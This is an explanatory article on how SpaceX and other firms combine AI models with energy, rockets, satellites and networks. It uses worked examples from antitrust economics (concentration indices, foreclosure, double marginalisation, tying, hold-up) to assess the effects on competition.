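# Vertical integration of AI with energy, transport and communications companies, and its effect on market concentration

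## Which companies combine AI with energy, rockets and networks

Vertical integration means that one company owns two or more stages in making and selling a product, such as an oil company that owns both wells and the refineries they supply. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models also own data centres, undersea cables, satellite networks or mobile operators, and some have begun to buy or build their own power supply. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, has gone furthest. It bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. That autumn it negotiated a merger with Tesla, the maker of electric cars and batteries that Musk also runs, but the talks failed in December.

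Vertical integration can make AI cheaper, because a firm that supplies itself doesn't pay a supplier's markup or wait behind other customers. It can also give one firm control of something its competitors cannot do without. Economists and courts have argued for decades about how to distinguish these effects in older industries. The AI deals are harder to judge because most are less than two years old and part of the business they are meant to serve does not exist yet.

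### The layers of AI supply

A layer is one stage in supplying AI. Electricity comes first because data centres use a great deal of it. Computing capacity is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train models and run them for users. Networks (fibre, undersea cables, mobile masts, satellites) carry users' requests and the models' answers. Models are the trained systems, such as SpaceX's Grok or Google's Gemini, and applications are the products through which people use them, such as chatbots, search engines, code editors and cars.

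Almost no AI service depends on satellite launches today, except through satellite internet. Launch belongs on the list because SpaceX and others want to build orbital data centres, which are groups of satellites that carry AI chips and run on solar power.

SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains why the company wants to combine so many layers of the business. It divides the cost of a token, the small unit of text or image that a model processes, into the model, the computing hardware and the energy. SpaceX expects to beat its competitors on hardware and energy, and writes that "the control of the physical stack" will determine the future of AI. This is good evidence of SpaceX's intentions but weaker evidence that it can achieve them, because a prospectus is written to sell shares.

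### Mergers, market power and the concentration index

A horizontal merger joins firms that sell competing products, such as two developers of AI models. A vertical merger joins a supplier and its customer, such as a power producer and a data-centre company that uses its electricity. A conglomerate merger joins firms that neither compete with nor supply each other, such as a satellite operator and a chain of clothes shops. A single deal often combines more than one of these types.

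Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. A cloud company with the only spare chips in a region has market power if it can raise its prices by a fifth and keep its customers. Foreclosure means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or offering it on worse terms. A rocket company with its own satellite network would foreclose a rival network by moving that rival's satellites to the back of the launch queue. A phone maker would foreclose rival voice assistants by allowing only its own on its phones.

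Foreclosure is effective only where there is a bottleneck, an input that rivals need and cannot replace at reasonable cost or in reasonable time. If a small power producer refuses to sell to a data centre, the data centre buys from someone else.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give

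40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classified markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index always rises when competitors merge. If the firms with 20 and 10 per cent combine, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

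Suppose that these four firms make AI models, and that three other firms, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, rent out computing capacity. The index for computing capacity is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the largest model developer buys the largest computing company, the shares in each layer do not change, so the indices stay at 3,000 for models and 3,800 for computing. A merger raises a layer's index by twice the product of the merging firms' shares in that layer, and in each layer here one of those shares is zero, so the increase is zero.

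Any harm to competition from a vertical merger would come after the merger. If the merged firm raises the price of computing capacity for the smallest model developer, that developer might lose half its sales to the merged firm. The shares of the model market would then be 45, 30, 20 and 5 percent, and the concentration index would rise to 3,350, but only after the damage was done. Anyone judging a vertical merger in advance therefore needs other evidence: whether the input is a bottleneck, whether the merged firm would earn more by withholding it than by selling it, and where rivals could get it instead.

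SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows how little the index measures. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80 per cent of all mass sent to orbit in each year since 2023, which by itself puts the index for launch above 6,400. The purchase did not change that number, since xAI had no rockets. The index also depends on which launches are counted. SpaceX's 80 per cent includes both captive supply (output that a firm uses itself), in this case launches of its own satellites, and merchant supply, the launches it sells to others. A customer buying a launch may care only about merchant supply.

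### How SpaceX added AI to rockets and satellites

SpaceX was vertically integrated before it owned any AI. Once it could land and reuse its rockets, it looked for new things to launch, and from 2019 it built Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites through which it sells internet access. SpaceX launched the satellites on its own rockets, which gave its launch business steady demand. By the end of March 2026, Starlink had about 9,600 satellites and 10.3 million subscribers.

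Musk's AI business developed separately, among his other holdings. He founded xAI, which develops the Grok models, in 2023, when he already owned the social network X, formerly Twitter. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X entirely with shares. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion* that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. This was fairly clearly a vertical merger, because X gives Grok a live stream of some 350 million posts a day, by SpaceX's count, and an audience already using the app.

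SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, noted that Musk was pushing to put AI data centres in space. If that happens, SpaceX's rockets and satellites will supply its own AI business, but SpaceX expects to deploy the first data-centre satellites in 2028 at the earliest. On the day of the purchase, the vertical link between rockets and AI models was mostly a plan, so the deal looked closer to a conglomerate merger.

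The merger also had a financial motive. xAI carried billions of dollars of debt and had little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX had a profitable satellite network and could raise money far more easily. A merger that funds a struggling affiliate may preserve competition, unlike foreclosure, by keeping in the market a developer that would otherwise have shrunk or sold out.

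SpaceX's next deal was for an application: Cursor, Anysphere's AI-assisted code editor. On 21 April 2026 SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later that year or pay $10 billion for joint work. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that $60 billion was 30 times Cursor's annualized revenue. Its analysts interpreted the deal as a bet that computing capacity was the constraint on Cursor's product, with the $10 billion as a hedge.

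On 12 June 2026, SpaceX sold more than 555 million shares at $135 each and raised some $75 billion, the largest initial public offering in history (Michigan Public, 2026). The stock closed its first day at $160.95, which valued the company above $2 trillion. Four days later, SpaceX had a binding agreement to buy Cursor, again for $60 billion in shares, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026). The listing allowed SpaceX to pay with shares that had a public market price.

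Cursor (2026) announced the completion of its deal with SpaceX on 14 August. Its team expected access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (the chips that do most AI computing) and promised customers more capable models at lower cost. This is the standard efficiency argument for a vertical merger. The deal was also partly horizontal, because Cursor was training its own models and SpaceX already had Grok.

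#### The Tesla talks

A merger with Tesla would have added batteries, cars and humanoid robots to SpaceX. On 20 October 2026 Musk told investors that both companies had formed special committees of independent directors to study a merger, and that he saw "a lot of merit" in it, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026). In late November *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the companies were discussing an all-share deal and might agree by the end of the year or soon after. On 3 December Tesla's chairwoman, Robyn Denholm, told the annual meeting that the negotiations had progressed but several complex issues remained.

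On 7 December, SpaceX and Tesla called off their merger talks. Tesla wrote in its filing that the committees could not agree on terms, including the valuation. SpaceX cited "price and other terms" and said it would pursue its "stand-alone strategy", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Both boards dissolved their committees, and the companies remain separate. *SpaceX, Tesla call off merger talks, SEC filing shows* (Varghese, 2026) put their combined market value at about $3.4 trillion and noted that Tesla did not indicate whether talks could resume.

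Albergotti (2026), in *SpaceX, xAI merger signals Big Tech’s evolution*, thought a merger of Tesla and SpaceX would not have raised a competition problem, at least on its face, because the two are "very different companies". This treats the merger as a conglomerate one and overlooks the trade between them. Tesla makes the Megapack batteries that SpaceX installs at its data centres. The two companies are jointly developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to operate computers as office workers do. KRDO reported in July that Musk had also raised the idea of Starlink connections in Tesla's robotaxis. The merger would therefore have had vertical parts, though their importance depends on whether other companies' batteries or satellite links would work as well.

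### Ownership, common control and long contracts

Musk runs both companies, but they are still separate firms. If a hypothetical launch company refuses to carry the satellites of an AI developer's rival, it might lose $10 million in profit while the AI developer gains an extra $15 million. A single firm that owned both businesses would come out $5 million ahead, so it would have a reason to refuse that a ​separate launch company lacks.

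If one firm owns both businesses, it comes out $5 million ahead and has a reason to refuse.

Suppose instead that the businesses are separate and one person controls both, with 40 per cent of the launch company's shares and 20 per cent of the AI developer's. The refusal would then be unprofitable for that person, who would lose $4 million on the launch shares and gain $3 million on the AI shares. If the two stakes were reversed, the person would lose $2 million and gain $6 million, so the refusal would be profitable. Under common control, the incentive therefore depends on how much of each company the person owns. The launch company's other shareholders, who bear most of its loss, can object or sue.

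If the companies share no owner, the launch company loses $10 million with nothing in return unless the AI developer pays it. A $12 million contract for exclusive service would leave both better off. Long contracts can therefore have many of the same effects as ownership, good and bad, but the companies have to agree on a price, and the arrangement ends when the contract does.

In its prospectus, SpaceX described the purchases of X and xAI as transactions between "entities under common control" and restated its past accounts to include both businesses. Musk already controlled all three companies, so the mergers changed who shares the gains and losses more than who has control. He kept that control after the share sale because Class B shares carry ten votes each.

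Musk has about 85 per cent of the votes at SpaceX but only about 20 per cent at Tesla, according to *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026). *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) put his Tesla stake at around 22 per cent. Chittum and Dow both conclude that Musk has to win over the other shareholders. Musk could not sit on either committee because he was, in his own words, a "conflicted party". He also said the merger needed the approval of holders of a majority of all Tesla shares, so every unvoted share would in effect count as a vote against. If the holders of 70 per cent of the shares had voted, more than 71 per cent of their votes would have had to be in favour.

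In July, JPMorgan analysts called the operational integration of Tesla and SpaceX "already deep", citing shared engineers and AI infrastructure, CTech reported. Five months later, the committees could not agree on a price. That failure is the best evidence so far that Tesla's interests are still treated as separate from SpaceX's, since two divisions of one company would not face that problem.

Terafab is a plan by SpaceX and Tesla to manufacture AI chips, which the chipmaker Intel joined in April 2026. KRDO described it as a joint venture with a factory in Austin, but SpaceX told investors in June that it and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework and had yet to negotiate any specific project, timetable or budget.

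A company with a minority stake in another gains when that company does well but cannot tell it what to do. Tesla, for example, holds shares in SpaceX. Electrek pointed out in July that a fall of roughly 30 per cent in SpaceX's stock would soon turn Tesla's paper gain on those shares into a loss.

### Who holds which layer

The table sorts eight companies by these forms of control. Alphabet is the parent of Google. SoftBank is a Japanese investment group that grew out of a software and telecoms business, and Reliance is an Indian conglomerate with roots in oil refining and textiles. "Part-owns" covers any stake short of full ownership, from a small shareholding to a majority.

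| Company | Electricity | Launch | Networks | Computing capacity | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Owns or rents gas turbines on site; owns Tesla-made batteries; contracts for grid power | Owns Falcon and Starship rockets | Owns Starlink; contracts with about 30 mobile operators | Owns the Colossus data centres; buys chips | Owns Grok | Owns X, the Grok app and Cursor |
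| Tesla | Owns battery and solar factories | Part-owns SpaceX (minority stake) | Contracts for Starlink at some charging stations | Owns a training cluster in Texas | Owns its driving models; contracts for Grok in cars | Owns its car software and robotaxi service |
| Alphabet | Agreed in December 2025 to buy the developer Intersect; contracts for nuclear, wind and solar power | Part-owns SpaceX (minority stake) | Owns or part-owns undersea cables | Owns data centres and chip designs | Owns Gemini; part-owns Anthropic | Owns Search, Android and YouTube |
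| Amazon | Contracts for nuclear, wind and solar power | Contracts with several rocket companies, including SpaceX | Owns the Leo satellite network | Owns data centres and chip designs | Owns Nova; part-owns Anthropic | Owns Alexa and its online shop |
| Microsoft | Contracts, including one for a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island | None | Part-owns undersea cables | Owns data centres; rents more from others | Owns MAI models; part-owns OpenAI | Owns Windows, Office and GitHub |
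| Meta | Contracts for nuclear and solar power | None | Owns or part-owns undersea cables | Owns data centres; part-owns a campus in Louisiana | Owns Llama and later models | Owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| SoftBank | Part-owns the developer SB Energy | None | Part-owns a Japanese mobile operator | Part-owns the chip designer Arm | Part-owns OpenAI | Part-owns the company behind LINE and Yahoo Japan |
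| Reliance | Owns solar and battery plants, some still under construction | None | Part-owns Jio, an Indian mobile operator; contracts to sell Starlink | Owns data centres under construction | Contracts with Google; joint venture with Meta | Part-owns Jio's apps |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are vertically integrated in AI, as Musk's SpaceX is, and own computing capacity, models and applications outright. Unlike SpaceX, they get most of their electricity under contract and own no rockets. SoftBank holds shares in companies at almost every layer but does not control several of them. Reliance is strong in power and phone networks but gets its AI models from American firms.

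Several of these companies also own stakes in one another. Meta and Google both bought into Jio's parent company in 2020. Google is also an investor in SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Google's Gemini. Albergotti doubted that Google would want to rely on Musk's companies for access to space, and he expected Google, Meta and Microsoft to look seriously at buying space companies. He thought Amazon could merge with Blue Origin, the rocket company that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns personally. For now, Amazon pays Blue Origin for launches as any other customer would.

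## Economic theory of vertical integration

Google has reason to worry about depending on SpaceX's rockets only if SpaceX would gain by using them against a competitor. From the 1950s, economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago argued that a firm with a monopoly in one layer of a supply chain usually gains nothing by extending it to the next. Most modern theories of harm from vertical integration began as replies to this argument.

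### The single monopoly profit

Suppose one company owns all the computing capacity in a country, and many small firms use it to provide an AI service. Each unit of the service takes one unit of capacity, which costs the owner $20 to supply. The small firms' only cost is buying capacity. Demand for the service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. Customers would buy 40 units if the price were $60, but only 20 if it were $80.

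Competition forces the small firms to sell at the price they pay for capacity, so the owner controls the retail price without owning any of them. Its profit is

(P − 20) × Q = (80 − Q) × Q,

which is highest at 40 units and a price of $60, and comes to $1,600. If the owner bought one of the small firms and refused to supply the others, it would face the same customers and the same costs. Its best price would still be $60 and its profit still $1,600. Excluding the other firms could even cost it money, since rivals with cheaper or more varied products add to what a monopolist can earn from its input, as Rey and Tirole (2006) note in *A Primer on Foreclosure*.

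Robert Bork and Richard Posner, who did much to spread this argument in the 1970s, concluded that a monopolist must have some other reason to integrate, such as lower costs. But the argument holds only under conditions that Salop (2017), in *Invigorating Vertical Merger Enforcement*, calls "extreme and very special".

The owner of capacity can collect the full profit through the price of capacity alone only if the service firms must use capacity in fixed proportions. If they can use less, for instance by running smaller models, they will do so whenever the owner raises its price. Buying the service firms lets the owner stop this substitution, which lowers costs but may also reduce competition among them. Riordan (2005), in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, concluded that the net effect on prices is hard to determine without detailed information about the industry.

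The owner must also be safe from new competitors, because a monopolist that fears entry may shut out today's customers to protect tomorrow's profit.

The theory assumes that no regulator limits the price of the input. If a regulator capped the price of capacity at $30, the small firms would sell at $30, customers would buy 70 units and the owner would earn $700. The owner could earn $1,600 by shutting the small firms out and selling the service itself at $60. Rey and Tirole note that regulated access prices may lead an owner to delay connecting its rivals or to give them a worse connection. This assumption matters for AI because governments often regulate the prices of electricity grids and telephone networks.

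Lastly, the owner must be able to dictate its terms. A supplier with two large customers must bargain with each, and while it is in dispute with one, the other gains sales. If the supplier has merged with the second customer, it receives all of that gain, whereas an independent supplier would receive none. The merged supplier can therefore hold out longer and, Riordan argues, get a higher price from the first customer.

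### Double marginalisation

Now replace the small service firms with a single one that has no competitors. The owner of the capacity sets a wholesale price, w, and the service firm adds its own markup. The service firm's profit is (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is highest when it sells (100 − w)/2 units. The owner can work this out too, so it chooses w to maximise

(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2.

The owner sets a wholesale price of $60, and the service firm then sells 20 units at $80. The owner earns $40 on each unit, or $800 in total, and the service firm earns $20 on each, or $400.

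If the two merge, the merged firm faces the true cost of $20 and sells 40 units at $60.

| | Wholesale price | Retail price | Units sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | $60 | $80 | 20 | $1,200 |
| Merged firm | None | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |

*Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (Spengler, 1950) is the usual reference for this argument. When the separate service firm raises its price, it ignores the $40 the capacity owner loses on every lost sale. The merged firm takes that loss into account and charges less. Customers also gain. The difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay rises from $200 to $800, although they still buy from a monopolist.

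A contract can produce the same result. If the owner sells capacity at its cost of $20 and adds a fixed fee of between $800 and $1,200, the service firm will sell 40 units at $60, and neither firm will be worse off than before. The owner has to know its customer's business well to set such a fee. According to Riordan, when the owner lacks that knowledge, bargaining generally leaves the wholesale price above cost, and a merger may help.

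Salop adds several other reasons for caution. Savings that the firms would have achieved by contract anyway should not count in a merger's favor. A merger removes no markup if the buyer's technology cannot use the supplier's product, as when software runs only on another maker's chips. The merged firm also has less reason to cut its price if doing so would take customers from rivals that buy its input. If a rival pays the merged firm $60 for capacity that costs $20 to supply, the merged firm loses $40 in wholesale profit on each sale it takes from that rival.

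### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) considers a large firm that still has competitors. The firm can try predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until its rivals give up. But it loses money at first, usually more than its smaller rivals do, and may not recover the money later. Making its rivals' inputs more expensive is profitable sooner. A rival with higher costs cuts its output at once, so the large firm can raise its price or sell more even if no rival leaves the market.

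A firm can raise its rivals' costs through vertical integration by buying a supplier with some market power and charging competitors more for the input. It gives up some profit on the input and gains more on the final product. The strategy is sure to be profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. If the price rises by $6 and the strategy costs the firm $2 a unit, a firm that keeps selling 1,000 units gains $4,000. Salop and Scheffman conceded that an upstream monopolist doesn't need this strategy if its customers use its input in fixed proportions, but they thought few industries fit this description.

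An integrated firm can also buy more of a scarce input than it needs, a strategy that Salop and Scheffman (1987) called "overbuying". Its purchases raise the market price for all buyers, but not the cost of the inputs it makes itself. An AI developer that made some of its own gas turbines, for example, might gain by bidding up the price of other manufacturers' turbines while those manufacturers could not expand production.

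The harm appears as soon as rivals' costs rise, which could be the first time they renew a contract after the merger. The main objection to the theory is that the necessary conditions are rare. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, applied the theory to two well-known cases and found that it fitted the facts of neither. They accepted that the theory was valid but thought its practical uses "extremely limited". Two cases are weak support for so broad a conclusion, but they show how easily someone could allege the strategy where it didn't happen.

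#### What the other suppliers do

If rivals can buy the input elsewhere, a merged firm cannot do them much harm alone. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) showed how rivals might still be harmed if the remaining suppliers raise their prices. Suppose that two suppliers, each with a cost of $20, sell the same input to two competing buyers. The suppliers undercut each other until the price is $20. One of them then merges with a buyer and commits to not supplying the other buyer for less than $30, so the remaining supplier can charge just under $30. The independent buyer's input costs rise by almost half, its merged competitor gains customers, and retail prices go up.

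The commitment is the weak point. If the remaining supplier charges $29.99, the merged firm can offer $29.98 and take the business without making its competitor any stronger. The other supplier cuts its price in turn, and both are soon back at $20. Choi and Yi (1996), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure with Investment*, review the dispute that followed. Ordover and his co-authors replied that in an open auction, where suppliers see each other's bids as the price falls, the merged firm would drop out early because it gains when its competitor pays more. Choi and Yi answer that the buyer could ask for sealed bids.

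Choi and Yi offer a different explanation, in which the merged firm invests less in making the input cheaply. Its higher cost limits how far it can undercut the other supplier, which can then charge more. This explanation does not depend on any firm keeping a promise, but the result holds in their analysis only where suppliers' markups before the merger were small. Riordan suggests that a merged firm could also build a reputation for refusing to sell, or design its product so that competitors cannot use it. A redesign is more convincing as a commitment if it would be slow and expensive to reverse.

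The independent buyer may also defend itself by merging with the remaining supplier. This can limit the harm, but it leaves every firm in the market integrated.

### The supplier's commitment problem

*Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) found a gap in the Chicago argument that exists even for a complete monopolist. If the owner of all the computing capacity in the earlier example sells to two service firms under private contracts, it should sell each firm 20 units to earn the full $1,600. The 40 units sell at $60 each, so each firm could pay up to $1,200 for its share.

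Once one firm has signed, however, the owner does better by secretly selling the other firm 30 units instead of 20. The retail price falls to $50, and the second firm takes in $1,500. After the $600 cost of supplying the capacity, that firm and the owner have $900 to share, compared with $800 if the owner had sold it 20 units. The firm that signed first takes in $1,000 from capacity it bought for $1,200.

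Service firms can foresee this, so they refuse to pay $1,200. In Hart and Tirole's model, the owner sells about 27 units to each firm, the retail price is about $47, and the owner's profit is $1,422. With nine service firms, the price would be $28 and the owner's profit would be $576. Rey and Tirole compare the owner to a patent holder who cannot resist selling more licences, so nobody will pay much for the early ones.

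A merger with one of the service firms removes the temptation, because selling to other firms would lower the price of the merged firm's own service. The merged firm supplies only itself, sells 40 units at $60 and earns the full $1,600. Customers are worse off once it cuts off the other firms.

The main objection is that the result depends on secrecy and on what each buyer believes about the other's contract. If all contracts are public, the owner can earn $1,600 without merging. Riordan points out that economists cannot easily observe these beliefs, which makes the theory hard to test. An exclusive contract with one service firm might work as well for the owner as a merger, but Hart and Tirole doubt that the firm could always check what the owner was selling to others, or that courts would enforce the contract.

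In the same model, a non-discrimination duty intended to protect the service firms raises the retail price from $47 to $60, because it stops the owner from making secret discounts. When the law requires the same terms for both firms, the owner can charge each a fixed fee of $400 plus $40 a unit. Each firm then buys 20 units, which results in the $60 retail price, and the owner earns $1,600. Rey and Tirole acknowledge that their analysis leaves out possible benefits of such rules. The duty is more likely to help where the owner has already merged with one of the firms and is refusing to supply the other.

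#### When the input is scarce

Hart and Tirole also considered suppliers that cannot produce enough for everyone. When chips and power are short, this case may describe AI better than the monopoly case does. A supplier that merges with one buyer sends its scarce output to that buyer, and the other, independent buyer loses a source of supply. Total output does not fall at first, so customers notice no change. The harm comes later, if the independent buyer gives up and the independent supplier stops investing because it has only one possible customer. To prevent that, the independent supplier may merge with the independent buyer, so one merger can lead to another.

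Hart and Tirole applied their theory to cement, airline reservation systems and a railway terminal in St. Louis. Other economists have since modeled vertical integration in AI.

### Entry into two layers, and collusion

Vertical integration can also protect a monopoly from new competitors. The US Department of Justice's 1984 merger guidelines, which Riordan quotes, set out three conditions for this. First, integration must be so extensive that a newcomer to one layer would have to enter another at the same time. Second, the need to enter both must make entry much harder. Third, the market in question must already be one where competition is likely to be weak.

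Riordan describes how an integrated firm might exploit this, following a model by the economists Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman. A newcomer has a better AI application but needs the incumbent's computing capacity. It plans to build its own data centres with its early revenue. If the incumbent refuses to sell it capacity now, the newcomer earns nothing and never builds the data centres. The single-profit argument fails here because the incumbent gives up some profit today to keep its monopoly of capacity later.

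The merging firms may be the most likely entrants into each other's markets. Salop gives the example of two monopolists in neighbouring layers. Each has a reason to enter the other's market, because more competition there would make complements cheaper and increase demand for its own product. A merger removes both threats of entry.

The harm in these cases may take years to appear and is hard to prove, because a company that never entered has no lost sales to show. The main objection is that newcomers can often avoid entering two layers by buying the missing input from an independent supplier or sharing the work with another newcomer. A launch company that refused to carry competitors' satellites would force those competitors to build their own rockets only if no other rocket was suitable.

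Integration may also help suppliers collude. A merged firm that still buys some of its input from outside sees rival suppliers' bids and can use them to check that nobody is breaking a price agreement. Riordan thought that the conditions for collusion through such exchanges of information were narrow. A merger might also remove a large buyer that used to tempt suppliers to undercut the agreed price.

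### When withholding pays

*The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints* (2017) criticises the modern literature as mostly "possibility theorems", with little discussion of when they are likely to apply in practice. Competition authorities try to narrow down when they apply with a calculation. Pittman, who was director of economic research at the Department of Justice's antitrust division, calls it "the vertical arithmetic" in *Three Economist's Tools for Antitrust and Merger Analysis*.

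A merged firm that refuses to supply a rival loses its margin on the input. It gains a margin on the final product whenever one of the rival's former customers comes over to it. Competition Policy International's *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020) accordingly asks whether a significant share of the lost sales would go to the merged firm, and whether winning them would be profitable. In its simplest form, withholding pays when

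share of lost sales captured × downstream margin > upstream margin given up.

The downstream margin here is the retail price less the full cost of serving the customer, including the cost of the input.

Suppose a company sells computing capacity to a rival AI developer and earns $4 a month for each of the rival's subscribers. It earns $10 a month from each subscriber to its own AI service. If it cuts the rival off and half of the subscribers the rival loses switch to the company's service, it gains 0.5 × $10 = $5 for every $4 it gives up, so cutting the rival off is profitable. If only 30 per cent switch, because most prefer a third company's service, it gains $3 for every $4 it gives up. It breaks even at 40 per cent.

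This assumes that the rival loses every subscriber it served with the withheld capacity. Suppose instead that the rival has 1,000 such subscribers and finds enough capacity elsewhere to keep 600 of them. The company still loses its $4 on all 1,000, or $4,000 a month, but it can capture only half of the 400 who leave, which brings in $2,000. The refusal that appeared profitable now loses the company $2,000 a month, even though it still captures half of the subscribers who leave the rival.

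A capacity shortage can strengthen a vertically integrated company's incentive to withhold capacity from its competitors. If the company can sell that capacity to a customer that doesn't compete with it, such as a hospital, it may lose no upstream margin. Withholding is then profitable even if very few of the competitors' subscribers switch to the company.

Kadner-Graziano (2024), in *Vertical mergers without foreclosure*, argues that economists have written a great deal about the incentive to foreclose, but that this incentive is irrelevant if the merged firm lacks the ability. He proposes a test of ability based on the firms' pre-merger margins, which authorities typically collect anyway. Shapiro (2019), in *Testing Vertical Mergers for Input Foreclosure*, recommends an inquiry with "off-ramps" that let an authority quickly close a case that raises no concern. Both approaches save effort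 in clear cases, but authorities must still estimate where customers would go, usually before any customer has had to choose.

Moresi and Salop (2020), in *When Vertical is Horizontal*, argue that a vertical merger raises "effective concentration" even though it leaves the concentration index unchanged. The merger puts an independent supplier that helped rivals compete under the ownership of a firm that gains when those rivals lose customers.

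### Tying and cross-funding

The usual concern about a purely conglomerate merger is tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. Such a merger gives the merged firm no input to withhold.

Posner answered this concern with an example from the age of punch cards. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second of computer time and ten cards, which cost 1 cent each on the open market. A computer monopolist can charge 90 cents for the second and let customers buy their cards elsewhere. If it makes them buy its own cards at 10 cents each, the cards alone come to $1, so it has to give the computer time away and gains nothing from the tie.

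Whinston (1989) replied in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* that the Chicago writers had assumed perfect competition in the market for the second product, with no advantage to large producers. A monopolist cannot gain by driving competitors out of such a market. Garces (2012) writes in *An Introduction to Whinston's Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion by M.D. Whinston* that Whinston gave the first formal proof that tying can foreclose competition.

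Suppose a company has a monopoly on satellite internet in a remote region. Each household would pay $50 a month for a connection that costs $20 to provide. The company also offers an AI assistant, which competes with one from a rival with high fixed costs. If the company sells the two products separately, a household that prefers the rival's assistant still buys the connection. If it sells them only as a package, it loses the $30 margin on the connection whenever a household turns the package down to buy the rival's assistant. It therefore has a strong reason to cut the price of the package. The rival then loses sales and may close because it can no longer cover its fixed costs.

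Low prices also hurt the company while the rival remains in the market. Whinston found that if all customers value the monopoly product equally, tying works only when the company commits to it in advance, for instance by building the assistant into the satellite terminal. A marketing policy that the company could drop next month would not deter rivals. If customers value the monopoly product differently, tying can be profitable without such a commitment.

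The result also changes if the second product is useless without the first. If AI assistants worked only over this company's satellites, the company would welcome rival assistants because they would make its connections more valuable. Whinston found exceptions where customers have an inferior alternative to the monopoly product or can use the second product without it. Most AI assistants work over any internet connection, so Posner's reassuring argument applies less well to them than to punch cards.

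The harm from tying appears once the rival has left, and until then customers may pay lower prices. The main objection is that the overall effect is uncertain even after the rival leaves. Whinston accepts that tying can benefit some customers, and that a market with high fixed costs may have had too many firms to begin with.

Cross-funding means using the profits of one business to cover the losses of another. A company with a profitable satellite network could sell AI below cost until specialist developers ran out of money, and then raise its prices. The harm would come with the price rise. Losses on AI reduce the company's total profit whichever business covers them, so the plan pays only if the company later recovers them, and high prices may attract new competitors before it does. Cross-funding gives a company the most advantage when rivals cannot raise money on similar terms. Companies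 also fund most of their new products this way, and the money may keep a weak competitor alive, as SpaceX's may have done for xAI.

The theory is more convincing where a regulator bases one business's prices on its costs. Rey and Tirole explain that a firm that owns such a business has an incentive to assign as many shared costs as possible to it. Suppose that a regulated power company also runs a data centre, and that both use a new $50 million substation. If the company assigns the whole cost to the power business and the regulator allows a 10 per cent return, its electricity customers pay $55 million and the data centre pays nothing. Customers see the increase in their next bills, and competing data centres face a subsidised rival. A regulator that notices can disallow the charge, and a price cap that does not rise with reported costs weakens the incentive.

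### Hold-up, coordination and speed

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying in a market involves the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing a price, and writing and enforcing a contract. A firm makes something itself when doing so costs less than buying it, with these costs included. From the 1970s, Oliver Williamson developed this idea by asking which transactions are hardest to manage by contract. He paid particular attention to investments that are worth much less to anyone but the intended customer.

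Suppose a power company can build a plant next to a remote data centre for $100 million. The electricity is worth $130 million to the data centre but only $60 million to anyone else. Before construction, any price between $100 million and $130 million suits both sides. Once the plant is built, the data centre can offer $65 million, and the power company will do better to accept because it could get only $60 million elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up. If the power company expects this to happen, it will not build the plant, and the two sides will lose a combined gain of $30 million.

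A long contract can fix the price in advance, but the parties cannot foresee every late chip delivery, change in demand or new emissions rule, and each event the contract does not cover gives one side a chance to renegotiate. A firm that owns both the power plant and the data centre avoids this bargaining. Hart and Tirole expect mergers of this kind to increase competition and lower prices by enabling investment that would not otherwise happen.

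Common ownership can also help a company change its products faster. A firm that owns its satellites, rockets and AI models can redesign a satellite around a new chip without renegotiating three contracts. This advantage is greatest where technology changes quickly and a delay of a few months is expensive.

Integration also has drawbacks. Hart and Tirole point out that a subsidiary's manager has less reason to find savings if the parent can take them, and that the subsidiary no longer has its own share price by which investors can judge its performance. An integrated supplier may also lose customers who don't want to depend on a competitor. Rey and Tirole use this to explain why the American telephone company AT&T decided in 1995 to separate from its equipment business. The regional telephone companies were major buyers of that equipment and were about to compete with AT&T, so they might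 have bought elsewhere.

Riordan presumes that a firm raises no competitive concern when it integrates by building new facilities, because this usually expands the market, whereas buying an existing supplier may deprive rivals of it. On this reasoning, SpaceX's purchases of xAI and Cursor need closer scrutiny than its construction of Starlink, which added a network.

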